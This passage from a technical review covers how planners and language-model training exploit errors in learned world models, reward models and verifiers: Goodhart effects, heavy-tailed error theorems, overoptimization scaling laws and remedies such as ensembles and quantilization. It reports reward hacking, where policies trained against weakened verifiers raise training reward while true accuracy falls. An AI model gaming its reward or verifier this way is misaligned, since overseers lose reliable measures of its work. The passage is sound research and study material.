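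Much of a standard search may be unnecessary. *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (2026) set a search budget for each of 16 combinations of model and task and found that, on average, 30% of the full search was enough. In 14 of the 16, the success rate was at most 2 percentage points below that of the full search. The budgets ranged from 3.3% to 80% of the full search, so no single cutoff would suit every planner. In *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?* (2026), all the candidate actions led to the same outcome in 82% of the states tested, so choosing among them could achieve very little.

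#### Telling a weak search from a misleading model

A planner can fail because it never tried a good plan, or because it tried one but the model gave a worse plan a better score. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, distinguish these cases using a plan known to work. They classify a failure as a search failure if the model gives that plan a better score than every plan the search tried, and as a scoring failure otherwise.

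On PushT, 29 of 34 failures with DINO-WM and 23 of 28 with JEPA-WM were search failures. On Wall, 19 of 25 failures with DINO-WM were search failures, another result that conflicts with that of Tian and colleagues. On Metaworld, a set of tasks for a robot arm, all 67 failures with DINO-WM were scoring failures. The cost worked well on Metaworld when computed from the images that plans actually produced, but it was close to useless when computed from predictions.

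Jia and colleagues then predicted that searching four times as many plans per round would lower both predicted and true cost on PushT, but only predicted cost on Metaworld. Both models behaved as predicted, although the difference between the tasks was clear only for DINO-WM.

| Task | Model | Successes, standard search | Successes, four times larger search |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT (96 problems) | DINO-WM | 62 | 70 |
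| PushT (96 problems) | JEPA-WM | 68 | 70 |
| Metaworld (112 problems) | DINO-WM | 45 | 43 |
| Metaworld (112 problems) | JEPA-WM | 27 | 34 |

On Metaworld, the larger search lowered the predicted cost in 108 of 112 problems but had almost no effect on DINO-WM's success. JEPA-WM's gain of seven could be due to chance.

A larger CEM search also moves to different plans, so the researchers ran a further test in which only the number of candidates varied, which is the setting of the optimizer's curse. If the errors average zero, are unrelated to true cost and have scale $\sigma$, the chosen plan's expected true cost exceeds that of the best of $N$ plans by at most $2\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}$. For each of 168 new Metaworld problems, they took 30 recorded action sequences. At least one sequence worked in 95% of the problems. DINO-WM's choice worked in 50%, compared with 45% for a random choice and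 about 80% for a choice based on the true cost. With more candidates, success rose from 47% to 63% on the problems where the model ranked them well and fell from 42% to 32% where it ranked them badly. Some difference was bound to appear, because the researchers sorted the problems by how well the model had ranked the executed plans.

A known solution is useful only if the planner could recognize it. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) replaced the learned model with the real simulator and let the planner look five steps ahead. Moving the target from five steps away to twenty reduced success from 92% to 41%. The planner failed because a path that gets closer to a distant target in five steps isn't always the right path to it.

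Jia and colleagues also varied the model's accuracy while keeping the task and planner fixed. They stored the numbers in the PushT models' predictors with fewer bits, which adds rounding errors. On 32 problems with DINO-WM, scoring failures made up 22% of all failures at full precision, 80% at 6 bits and 100% at 3 bits. JEPA-WM tolerated more rounding, and scoring failures became the majority of its failures only at 4 bits. They also started CEM from recorded action sequences on 96 new problems. With DINO-WM, it solved 86 at full precision, 44 at 5 bits and none at 3 bits. Averaging the 30 most relevant recordings, without using a model, solved 53.

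## Experiments and theorems on optimizing against a learned reward model

The planner experiments each compare only a few search budgets, partly because researchers must run every plan in a simulator to learn its true return. Learned reward models allow much finer measurements. A reward model is a network trained on pairs of answers to predict which one a person would prefer, and AI companies use its scores to improve their language models. As with a planner's learned model, engineers fit it to data and then search for inputs that score highly. Researchers can draw thousands of answers to one question and work out which one best-of-N would have picked at every N. They can also replace the human judges with a larger reward model and treat its scores as the true ones.

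Gao, Schulman and Hilton took this approach in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A "gold" model with 6 billion parameters served as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers written by a language model, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as "preferred", so the labels contained no random noise. They trained proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs, then searched for answers with high proxy scores and recorded those answers' gold scores. They searched using either best-of-N, with N up to 60,000, or reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model itself.

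With both methods, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Larger proxies and more training pairs led to higher gold scores and a smaller decline. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 pairs were barely better than chance.

These curves are averages over many questions, and results on single questions are much more erratic. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers according to a small proxy was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and scored −0.34, and the best of 30,000 was about a pothole and scored 0.55.

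### KL divergence as a measure of search strength

To put both methods on one scale, Gao and colleagues measured how far each had moved from the original language model. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the original probability of answer $y$ and $\pi(y)$ is its probability after optimization, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

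It is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the optimized model concentrates on answers that used to be rare.

For best-of-N it depends only on N. Let $u$ be the fraction of the original model's answers that score lower than a given answer. Best-of-N multiplies that answer's probability by $N u^{N-1}$, because the other $N-1$ draws must all score lower. The logarithm of this factor is $\ln N + (N-1)\ln u$, and $\ln u$ averages $-1/N$ for the winning answer, so

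$$D_{\text{KL}} = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

This is 5.9 for N = 1,000 and 10.0 for N = 60,000. The fitted curves use its square root, $d$, which is 2.4 and 3.2 for these two values. With $R$ as the gain in gold score over the original model, the curves are

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each method. The slope of the best-of-N curve is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, where the gain is $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. (A caption in the paper calls $\alpha/(2\beta)$ the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) The gain is back to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If the peak were at N = 1,000, losing the whole gain would take about 50 billion answers per question. The reinforcement-learning curve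 peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and is back to zero at 2.7 times that distance.

The researchers chose the best-of-N formula from data up to N = 1,000, then ran the search up to N = 60,000, and the formula still fitted. This is better evidence than if they had chosen the formula after seeing all the data, although the test extended the range of $d$ by only about 30%.

KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing different optimization methods. Reinforcement learning diverged much further than best-of-N before reaching a given improvement, and before its gold score began to fall. A model can change in many ways that increase the divergence without affecting the score. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

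### What the fall in gold score implies

With independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would always rise with the proxy score, as the calculation for the optimizer's curse showed. Gao and colleagues therefore conclude that either the noise has a different distribution or some other mechanism is involved. They attribute the linear part of the curve to regressional Goodhart, which makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score. This fits the optimizer's curse well, because the expected maximum of $N$ normal draws is close to $1.3d$ for $N$ between 300 and 9,000, so normal noise would produce nearly a straight line in $d$.

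They expect the falling part, $-\beta d^2$ for best-of-N, to come mainly from extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy would learn that longer is always better, and a strong search would find answers too long for that to be true.

The results are compatible with this interpretation but don't establish it, since several mechanisms can produce a peak. Best-of-N drew its candidates from the same kind of source as the training answers, so the search selected rare answers without moving to a new distribution. That can still count as extremal Goodhart if being outside the training data is a matter of degree. But the experiment didn't test the interpretation directly, which would require varying only the candidates' distance from the training data.

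The effects of model size and data don't settle the question either. Larger proxies have a smaller $\beta$, which Gao and colleagues see as a sign of robustness, but a larger network can reduce most kinds of error. More training pairs reduce chance errors and also include more of the rare answers on which extremal Goodhart depends.

### Heavy-tailed error

A rival explanation keeps the noise independent and drops the assumption that it is normal. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values are more common than under any exponential decay, meaning that $e^{tx}\,\Pr(X > x)$ grows without limit for every $t > 0$. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied a proxy that is the sum of the true value and an error. They proved that if the proxy is heavy-tailed under the original model, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy score and a KL divergence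 from that model arbitrarily close to zero. If the true value is light-tailed, policies this close to the original model have almost the same average true value as it does.

The proof constructs the policy. Choose a high threshold $t$ and raise the probability of scoring above it from its original value $q$ to $c/t$, keeping the relative probabilities on each side of the threshold unchanged. Every answer above the threshold scores at least $t$, so for large $t$ the average score rises by roughly $c$ or more. The cost is

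$$D_{\text{KL}} \;\le\; \frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{q} \;\le\; \frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{1}{q}$$

as long as $c/t$ is between $q$ and 1. With a heavy tail, $\ln(1/q)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the cost goes to zero as the threshold rises.

Suppose the probability of scoring above $t$ is $t^{-3}$, and $c$ is 1. The average score then rises by more than 1, and the KL divergence is 0.37 when $t$ is 10, 0.08 when it is 100 and 0.013 when it is 1,000. If scores instead follow a standard normal distribution, the same change gives KL divergences of 5, 50 and 500. The smallest KL divergence that can raise a standard normal average by 1 is 0.5, which comes from shifting the whole distribution.

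The theorem shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues note that whether training finds one depends on how the optimization proceeds. They also prove a result closer to best-of-N, in which they keep only answers whose proxy score exceeds a threshold and raise the threshold. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, the average true value of the surviving answers eventually returns to that of a random answer. If the error's tail is instead lighter than any exponential, the average true value grows without limit, provided the true value has no upper bound.

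The next table gives a numerical example. The true value is standard normal, and the error is independent of it, with mean 0 and variance 1. The heavy-tailed error follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to have variance 1.

| Proxy score | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error | Candidates that score higher, heavy-tailed error |
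|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1 in 16 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 in 64 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1 in 200 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 1 in 880 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 1 in 4,500 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 | 1 in 37,000 |

With heavy-tailed error, a proxy score of 10 almost always comes from an enormous error, and the true value is close to that of a random candidate. With normal error, a score of 10 is a one-in-a-trillion event, but on average half of the score is true value. The correlation between proxy and true value is 0.71 in both cases, because the two errors have the same variance, so it can't be used to tell the cases apart.

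Exponential tails are a borderline case. Kwa and colleagues state that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, a weak enough KL penalty allows unlimited improvement in true value, but exponential error is a counterexample. Suppose the true value is exponential with mean 0.5 and the error is exponential with mean 1. However high the total, the true value then averages at most 1, so selecting for a high total can at most double its average.

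El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call such a plateau a weak Goodhart's law, and use the strong form for cases where further optimization does harm. For a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1, they prove that exponential error gives the weak form and error with a power-law tail gives the strong form. In the strong case, the goal's value first rises as optimization increases, then falls back to the average of a random choice. Heavy-tailed error doesn't always have this effect, because the result also depends on the goal's tail. If both have power-law tails and the goal's is heavier, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top candidates approaches 1.

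#### Measuring the tails

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model were close to normally distributed. For 30,000 strings of random words and symbols, the smaller model's scores were also close to normally distributed, but it was unclear whether the larger model's scores were heavy-tailed.

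Since random samples provide little information about the far tail, they also searched for strings with very high scores, using a method developed to find text that defeats a model's safety training. A policy that produced the best of these strings 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by less than 0.03. With the same divergence, best-of-N could choose among 1.7 million answers. The string's score and probability were both far too low to create the failure described in the theorem.

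This is evidence against heavy tails, but it concerns the scores of two models, not the errors themselves. A sample of 16,000 is also too small to test answers as rare as the best of 60,000. Kwa and colleagues concede that the proxies in the earlier experiments may have had heavier tails than these open models.

### Errors that depend on the true value

If the error is light-tailed, the gold score most likely falls because the error is related to the true value, as Kwa and colleagues suggest. A high proxy score may depend on features that make an answer worse. This overlaps with extremal Goodhart, since extreme length makes an answer both bad and overrated.

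Dependence can do damage even if the error averages zero at every true value. In an example from the same paper, the true value is standard normal, answers between −1 and 1 have normal error, and all others have none. The highest proxy scores then come from the mediocre answers, since only they can get a large boost from error. The true value of the top-scoring answers therefore approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the better answers in the middle group need less error to reach a high score, so they dominate.)

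If the noise is greatest for the worst answers, strong selection can do worse than picking at random. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove this for normal noise in *Whether or Where?* and confirm it in simulations. In one simulation where selection failed, the proxy's ranking accuracy was 83%. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the error has the same mean and variance at every value of the goal and only the thickness of its tail varies. Optimizing the proxy then drives the expected value of the goal to minus infinity.

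Majka and El-Mhamdi examine dependence more systematically in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. If the goal and the error are jointly normal with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$, the expected goal among candidates that score above a high threshold $m$ is approximately

$$\frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}\; m$$

They assume that the goal varies more than the error, which makes the fraction positive, so the goal keeps rising. They call this benign because the correlation among the top candidates goes to zero without stopping the improvement. Without that assumption the fraction can be negative, but then the proxy is misleading from the start. The goal doesn't rise and then fall in either case, so the measured peak in gold score rules out every jointly normal relation between the true value and the error, whether or not they are independent.

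Their second example combines heavy tails with dependence. Large errors tend to occur where the goal is small, and selection drives the goal to zero, its minimum. The decline is faster when the error's tail is lighter. If $b$ now denotes the exponent that sets how light the tail is, the expected goal falls in proportion to $m^{-(b-1)}$, so doubling the threshold divides it by 4 when $b = 3$ and by 16 when $b = 5$. Someone who measures only the tail can therefore misjudge how much harm a search will do.

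### Later measurements

Gui and colleagues express best-of-N in a form that covers all these cases. Let $Q(u)$ be the average true value of answers whose proxy score is higher than a fraction $u$ of the others. The true value that best-of-N achieves is then

$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$$

With 64 candidates, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores. The achieved value can fall as N grows only if $Q$ decreases somewhere. A fault confined to the top 0.1% of scores has little effect until N is near 1,000, so a curve that is still rising at the largest N tested may still fall at larger N.

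They also examined 13 learned reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per question. In 6 of the 65 model-task combinations, all on a set of programming problems, the answers in the top eighth of scores were worse than average. Accuracy clearly rose and then fell in only one combination, peaking at N = 2 and losing 5.9 percentage points by N = 32. With three other models, accuracy fell as soon as N exceeded 1, by 8 to 17 points in total. A model that lowers accuracy with only two candidates is bad at ranking ordinary programs, which resembles a systematic error within the data more than extremal Goodhart.

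On mathematics problems with 256 answers each, no reward model that saw both question and answer showed a clear decline, but these budgets are much smaller than 60,000. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), the gold score of candidates selected by a learned verifier peaked near N = 512 and fell to 0.10 by N = 2,048, while the score of candidates selected by running them kept rising, to 0.83.

Gui and colleagues found that the spread of a model's top scores poorly predicted where a smaller N would help. It scored 0.355 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. This weakens the inference that errors are harmless when scores are light-tailed. It also raises a doubt about *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026), which uses the tail of the scores to decide how aggressively to select.

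#### How much search the data can support

Gao and his co-authors found no clean formula for the effect of more training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) looked for one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and 8,192 answers to each of 128 test questions. They increased the number of training comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached at any N. This peak grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, and $M$ itself explained 57%, so we can't tell from these data which of the two logarithmic formulas is better. For the larger proxies, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fitted significantly better than $\ln M$.

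They derive the formula from a model in which every answer's true value is an independent normal draw with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $M$ comparisons give information about at most $2M$ answers. With a KL divergence of at most $K$, the improvement is then at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the fraction of answers that are relevant to a given question. A larger $K$ stops helping once it exceeds the logarithm of the data. This matches the finding of Jiang and colleagues that planners with more data can use a longer horizon. But it explains only why the improvement stops. In their construction the proxy is the expected true value given the comparisons, like the Bayesian correction for the optimizer's curse, and optimizing such a proxy never lowers the expected true value.

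#### Reinforcement learning against imperfect verifiers

Many recent systems train language models against a verifier, which marks each answer as right or wrong. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, treat its mistakes as random, with a fixed rate $\rho_0$ of accepting wrong answers and a fixed rate $\rho_1$ of rejecting correct ones. If the policy is correct with probability $c$, its expected reward is

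$$\rho_0 + (1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1)\,c$$

This rises with $c$ as long as the two error rates add up to less than 1. Random mistakes therefore slow learning but give the policy nothing to exploit.

A policy can exploit a verifier's mistakes when they depend on the answer. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports training the same language model for 150 steps against several deliberately weakened verifiers, while an exact verifier also scored every answer. With one weakened verifier, the training reward reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. With another, which measured only recall, the training reward reached 0.974 and the true reward ended at 0.692, as citations rose from 6.1 to 7.4 per answer. A third weakness did no harm. The final scores come from only 96 held-out cases, so the size of each fall is uncertain. But each fault was built in before training, so lucky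 estimates can't be the main cause.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that what engineers observe during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is in general not enough to detect wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

### What carries over to planners

According to *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, the question of how far a policy can be optimized against a learned verifier is largely undeveloped in robotics. Whether a result about learned reward models also applies to planners therefore has to be argued case by case.

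The best-of-N results apply exactly to a planner that draws plans from a fixed distribution, because the formula for $V(N)$ uses only each candidate's score and true value, whether the candidate is an answer or a plan.

For planners that search in rounds, KL divergence is more informative than the number of candidates. If the model's error is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$ across random plans, the average error of the chosen plans is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2D_{\text{KL}}}$, by the argument that Aouad and colleagues use for true values. In the earlier example with plans of 50 numbers, best-of-N with 9,000 candidates has a divergence of 8.1, so the bound is 4.0 standard deviations, and the actual error was 3.8. The cross-entropy method scored the same number of plans, but its final sampling distribution has a divergence of about 1,100 from the first. The bound is then 47 standard deviations,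 and the actual error was almost exactly that. KL divergence gives no finite bound for a gradient planner that returns a single plan, because the divergence of a single plan from any continuous distribution is infinite.

Heavy tails are unlikely to explain the failures Tian and colleagues recorded. Their planners scored a plan by its predicted distance from the goal, which can't be less than zero, so the model could not overrate a plan by more than its true distance. A planner that adds up predicted rewards has no such limit. If a model's error is multiplied by a random factor at every step, it will be roughly lognormal after many steps, and therefore heavy-tailed. Long plans could then have heavy-tailed errors even if one-step errors are normal, unless the rewards are bounded.

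The two kinds of model also make different errors. A reward model can be wrong only about the value of a language model's answer, because the score doesn't change the text, whereas a planner's model can be wrong about what will happen. Replanning can correct some of the planner's mistakes along the way. Planner experiments also have a better stand-in for the truth. Gao and colleagues warn that their results may not transfer to real human judgments because reward models resemble one another, so the gold model may share some of the proxy's errors. A physics simulator does not learn from the recordings used to fit the planner's model, so there is no reason to expect it to share that model's errors.

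## What the success and failure of remedies show

Remedies for model exploitation usually assume something about the model's errors, so trying a remedy also tests its assumption. For example, if averaging several models prevents bad plans, the errors probably differed from model to model. The test is weak if the remedy would also work against other kinds of error.

### Second models and ensembles

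Re-scoring the winning plan with a second model, or averaging several models, helps only against errors that the models don't share.

Suppose each model's error on a plan has variance 1. A share $\rho$ of this variance comes from an error that all the models make on that plan, and the rest is independent from model to model. True returns also have variance 1, everything is normal, and the planner picks the best of 300 plans. With a single model, the winner is overrated by 2.0 on average. A fraction $\rho$ of that comes from the shared error, and a second model repeats it. Averaging $K$ models leaves an error variance of

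$$v = \rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}$$

and by the earlier formula for normal noise the disappointment is then $v\, m_N / \sqrt{1+v}$.

| Share of error variance common to all models | Overestimate that remains after re-scoring the winner | Disappointment, average of 5 models | Disappointment, average of unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

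Averaging the models' predictions also leads to better plans. With five models, the chosen plan's true return rises from 2.0 to 2.6 if the models' errors are independent, but only to 2.1 if the models share 90% of the error variance. Re-scoring the winning plan corrects the estimate of its return but doesn't change which plan is chosen, unless the engineer rejects it and looks for another.

Averaging helps less against a directed search. In the example with plans of 50 numbers and equal true returns, 30 rounds of the cross-entropy method reached an error of 47 standard deviations. Averaging five models with independent errors divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt 5$, but the search can still reach 47 of these smaller standard deviations if the averaged error depends about equally on all 50 numbers. The final error is then 21 of the original standard deviations, or 36 if the models share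 half of their error variance. This fits the failure of Goodfellow and colleagues' average of twelve image classifiers.

### Training on perturbed inputs and on the planner's own plans

In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues (2025) proposed two possible reasons why gradient planners did badly with the released DINO-WM models. The search might lead to states that the training data didn't cover, where the model predicts badly. Or the predicted cost might have so many dips and flat stretches that gradient descent gets stuck. For each possible problem, they designed a way of retraining the released models.

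Online world modeling addresses the first. A gradient planner plans from the start of a recorded trajectory to its end, a simulator carries out the plan, and the resulting states join the training data. The method needs a simulator, which can be slow. On Wall, simulating 25 steps took 4.5 seconds, compared with 0.03 seconds for the model.

Adversarial world modeling addresses the second and needs only the recordings. For each recorded transition, the program looks for the small changes to the encoded state $z_t$ and the action $a_t$ that most increase the prediction error, and trains the model on the changed inputs:

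$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta_z,\, \delta_a} \lVert f_\theta(z_t + \delta_z,\, a_t + \delta_a) - z_{t+1} \rVert^2\right]$$

Limits on each entry of $\delta_z$ and $\delta_a$ keep the changes small. The program approximates the inner maximum with a single gradient step, much like Goodfellow and colleagues' attack on image classifiers. The target $z_{t+1}$ is still the recorded next state, although a changed action would lead to a slightly different state. The model therefore learns to react less to small changes, even when its reaction was correct.

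The table gives success rates in percent. The gradient planner uses Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each number in the plan.

| Task | Planner | Released model | Online world modeling | Adversarial world modeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | Gradient, single plan | 54 | 52 | 82 |
| PushT | Gradient, replanning | 76 | 76 | 92 |
| PushT | CEM, single plan | 78 | 90 | 94 |
| PushT | CEM, replanning | 92 | 92 | 92 |
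| PointMaze | Gradient, single plan | 24 | 14 | 70 |
| PointMaze | Gradient, replanning | 68 | 88 | 94 |
| PointMaze | CEM, single plan | 90 | 62 | 88 |
| PointMaze | CEM, replanning | 90 | 96 | 98 |
| Wall | Gradient, single plan | 10 | 18 | 34 |
| Wall | Gradient, replanning | 80 | 80 | 94 |
| Wall | CEM, single plan | 32 | 54 | 30 |
| Wall | CEM, replanning | 82 | 90 | 94 |

(The DINO-WM paper had reported 74% for the released model on Wall with a single CEM plan, but Parthasarathy and colleagues could not reproduce that result.) All the rates are multiples of 2%, which would be consistent with 50 trials each. If so, a difference of less than about 15 points could easily be chance.

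With adversarial world modeling and replanning, the gradient planner did at least as well as CEM with the released model on all three tasks, in about a tenth of the time. The benefit was less consistent elsewhere. In a task where a robot arm pushes a rope into shape, the distance from the goal after gradient planning fell from 1.73 to 0.93. In a similar task with loose particles, it fell from 0.30 to 0.24, but the distance after CEM rose from 0.22 to 0.28. With a different type of world model on Wall, neither planner succeeded more than 8% of the time, regardless of how the model was trained.

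Online world modeling gave the gradient planner a clear gain only on PointMaze with replanning. On PushT, the model predicted planned trajectories less accurately than recorded ones before retraining, and more accurately afterwards, but the gradient planner's success didn't improve. The reversal could also have occurred because the model became worse at predicting the recorded trajectories. Still, poor predictions along the planner's path were probably not the main obstacle on PushT.

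A weak search is a more likely explanation. With the released models, switching from plain gradient descent to Adam raised success with replanning from 56% to 76% on PushT, from 42% to 68% on PointMaze and from 12% to 80% on Wall. If the planner had failed mainly by finding overrated plans, a better optimizer should have found more of them. Jia and colleagues also classified most DINO-WM failures on PushT as search failures. So part of what adversarial world modeling repaired may not have been exploitation. On one two-dimensional slice of the possible PushT plans, the predicted cost was smoother after this training, with a wider basin around the best plan. A smoother cost could help CEM too, even though CEM uses no gradients.

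### Blocking gradients through the state

Psenka and colleagues left the model alone and changed which gradients the planner follows. Their planner, GRASP, adjusts a plan's intermediate states as well as its actions, so during the search a plan may contain states that its actions would not produce. This lets the program evaluate all the steps in parallel. It minimizes

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \lVert F(\bar s_t, a_t) - s_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \gamma \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \lVert F(\bar s_t, a_t) - g \rVert^2$$

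where $F$ is the model and $g$ is the goal. The first sum measures how far the plan's states depart from the model's predictions, and the second pulls every prediction toward the goal. The bar means that the program treats $s_t$ as a constant when it computes gradients through the model. The search therefore can't follow the tiny changes to a state that make the model predict immediate arrival at the goal. The planner also adds random noise to the states, to get out of poor solutions such as a straight path through a wall.

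Blocking these gradients has a price, which Psenka and colleagues state as a theorem. No differentiable loss can have exactly the plans that obey the model as its minima if its gradients ignore how the model's predictions change with the state. For the proof, take a plan with two steps, a fixed start $s_0$ and a fixed goal $g$. The planner chooses the middle state $s_1$ and two actions. The loss $\Phi$ may depend on these choices and on what the model predicts for each step. If $y_1$ is the prediction for the second step, the gradient of the loss with respect to $s_1$ is

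$$\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial s_1} + \left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial s}(s_1, a_1)\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial y_1}$$

Two models can make the same predictions at these points and still have any two slopes there. If the gradient must be the same for both, $\partial \Phi / \partial y_1$ must be zero, so the loss can't depend on the second prediction. Two models with identical first steps could then differ in whether the goal is reachable from room A but not from room B, or the reverse. The loss is the same for both models and so has the same minima, but different plans reach the goal in each.

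GRASP therefore needs some ordinary gradients. After every 100 updates, it takes 25 steps of gradient descent through the whole predicted sequence, changing only the actions. On PushT with plans of 40 steps, GRASP succeeded in 59.0% of trials with this gradient descent and 1.6% without it. Success was 46.6% when the main updates included state gradients, and 54.8% when the noise was removed. Each figure comes from about 500 trials, so the first two drops from 59.0% are too large to be chance.

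The advantage over CEM appeared on longer plans.

| Steps in the plan | CEM | Gradient descent | GRASP | Median time of successful searches, CEM and GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 61.4% | 51.0% | 59.0% | 35 s and 9 s |
| 50 | 30.2% | 37.6% | 43.4% | 96 s and 15 s |
| 60 | 7.2% | 16.4% | 26.2% | 83 s and 49 s |
| 80 | 2.8% | 6.4% | 10.4% | 132 s and 59 s |

According to the paper, however, these figures measure "task success under the learned world model". Taken literally, this means that a plan counts as a success if the model predicts that it reaches the goal. On that reading, a planner that exploited the model's errors more would score higher, so the results show that GRASP searches better but not that its plans work more often in reality.

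The ablation supports the adversarial account for planners that adjust states directly. It is weaker evidence about why ordinary planners fail. Those planners choose only actions and compute every later state from the model, so they can't adjust a state independently of the actions.

### Penalties for uncertain predictions

MOPO and MOReL, two methods from 2020, assume that errors are worst where the data are thin and that the model's uncertainty is high there. MOPO lowers the predicted return wherever an ensemble's predictions are uncertain. MOReL ends a simulated sequence when the uncertainty passes a threshold, so that the policy learns to stay in regions that the data cover well.

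A short argument shows what a good penalty would achieve. Suppose each plan has a penalty $U$ at least as large as the model's error on it, in either direction, and the planner picks the plan $c$ with the highest $\hat J - U$. If $b$ is the best plan, then

$$J(c) \;\ge\; \hat J(c) - U(c) \;\ge\; \hat J(b) - U(b) \;\ge\; J(b) - 2U(b)$$

Regret is at most twice the penalty on the best plan, however much the model overestimates other plans. This bound does not depend on what causes the errors. If the best plan is far from the data, its penalty will be large and the planner may reject it.

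Finding such a penalty is the hard part, because disagreement within an ensemble reflects only the errors its members don't share. If they share 90% of the error variance and the true standard error is 1, the standard deviation of their predictions will be only about 0.3. In the robot example, straight lines fitted to different noiseless data sets over the same range of pushes all coincide, so the penalty is zero everywhere and the planner still picks the force that yields no reward.

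In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) still call this kind of pessimism the typical response to model exploitation, but object that it limits how far a policy can generalize. Why pessimism works is less settled than it was in 2020, because Sims and colleagues found failures even with the true dynamics, which suggests that the problem lies in the value estimates rather than the dynamics model. COMBO, a 2021 successor to MOPO, directly lowers the value estimates for unfamiliar states and actions, without measuring uncertainty. Penalties still improved some of Ni and colleagues' results, which is a reason to keep them but doesn't show that they work by preventing exploitation of the dynamics model.

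### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor proposed a different kind of caution in 2016, called quantilization. The planner samples plans from a distribution that engineers already trust, such as the plans human operators would choose. It ranks these plans by predicted return and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$. With $q = 0.01$ and 1,000 sampled plans, it picks at random from the ten with the highest predicted return.

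No plan can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution $p$. For any harm $C$ that is never negative, the expected harm is therefore limited:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[C] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_p[C]$$

Suppose one trusted plan in a million would destroy the robot. With $q = 0.01$, the chance of destroying it is at most one in 10,000, even if the model gives every such plan a top score. The bound holds whether the model's errors come from noisy estimates, adversarial plans or failed extrapolation.

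In the pushing example, let the trusted distribution be the recorded forces, spread evenly from 0 to 1. Picking from the top 10% gives a force between 0.9 and 1 and a true return of 2.9 on average. This is better than the 1.7 of a typical recorded push, or the 0 the planner gets by choosing a force of 4. The best available return is 4, but it requires a force of 2, which is outside the trusted distribution.

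Best-of-N has a similar guarantee if its candidates come from a trusted distribution. It makes no plan more than $N$ times as likely as it was under that distribution, so picking the best of 100 has the same limit on expected harm as picking randomly from the top 1%. The cross-entropy method loses this protection because it changes its sampling distribution.

The bound is useful only if the trusted plans rarely cause harm and include some good ones. It also has to apply to whole plans, because quantilizing each of 25 actions separately with $q = 0.1$ could make a plan up to $10^{25}$ times as likely, which would make the bound useless.

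### Asking people which predictions look realistic

A person who can't demonstrate a task may still notice that a predicted robot has passed through a wall. Bhamidipaty and colleagues use such judgments to correct the model itself. An annotator sees two imagined transitions and picks the more physically realistic one. If $\ell$ is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a transition, training adjusts the model so that

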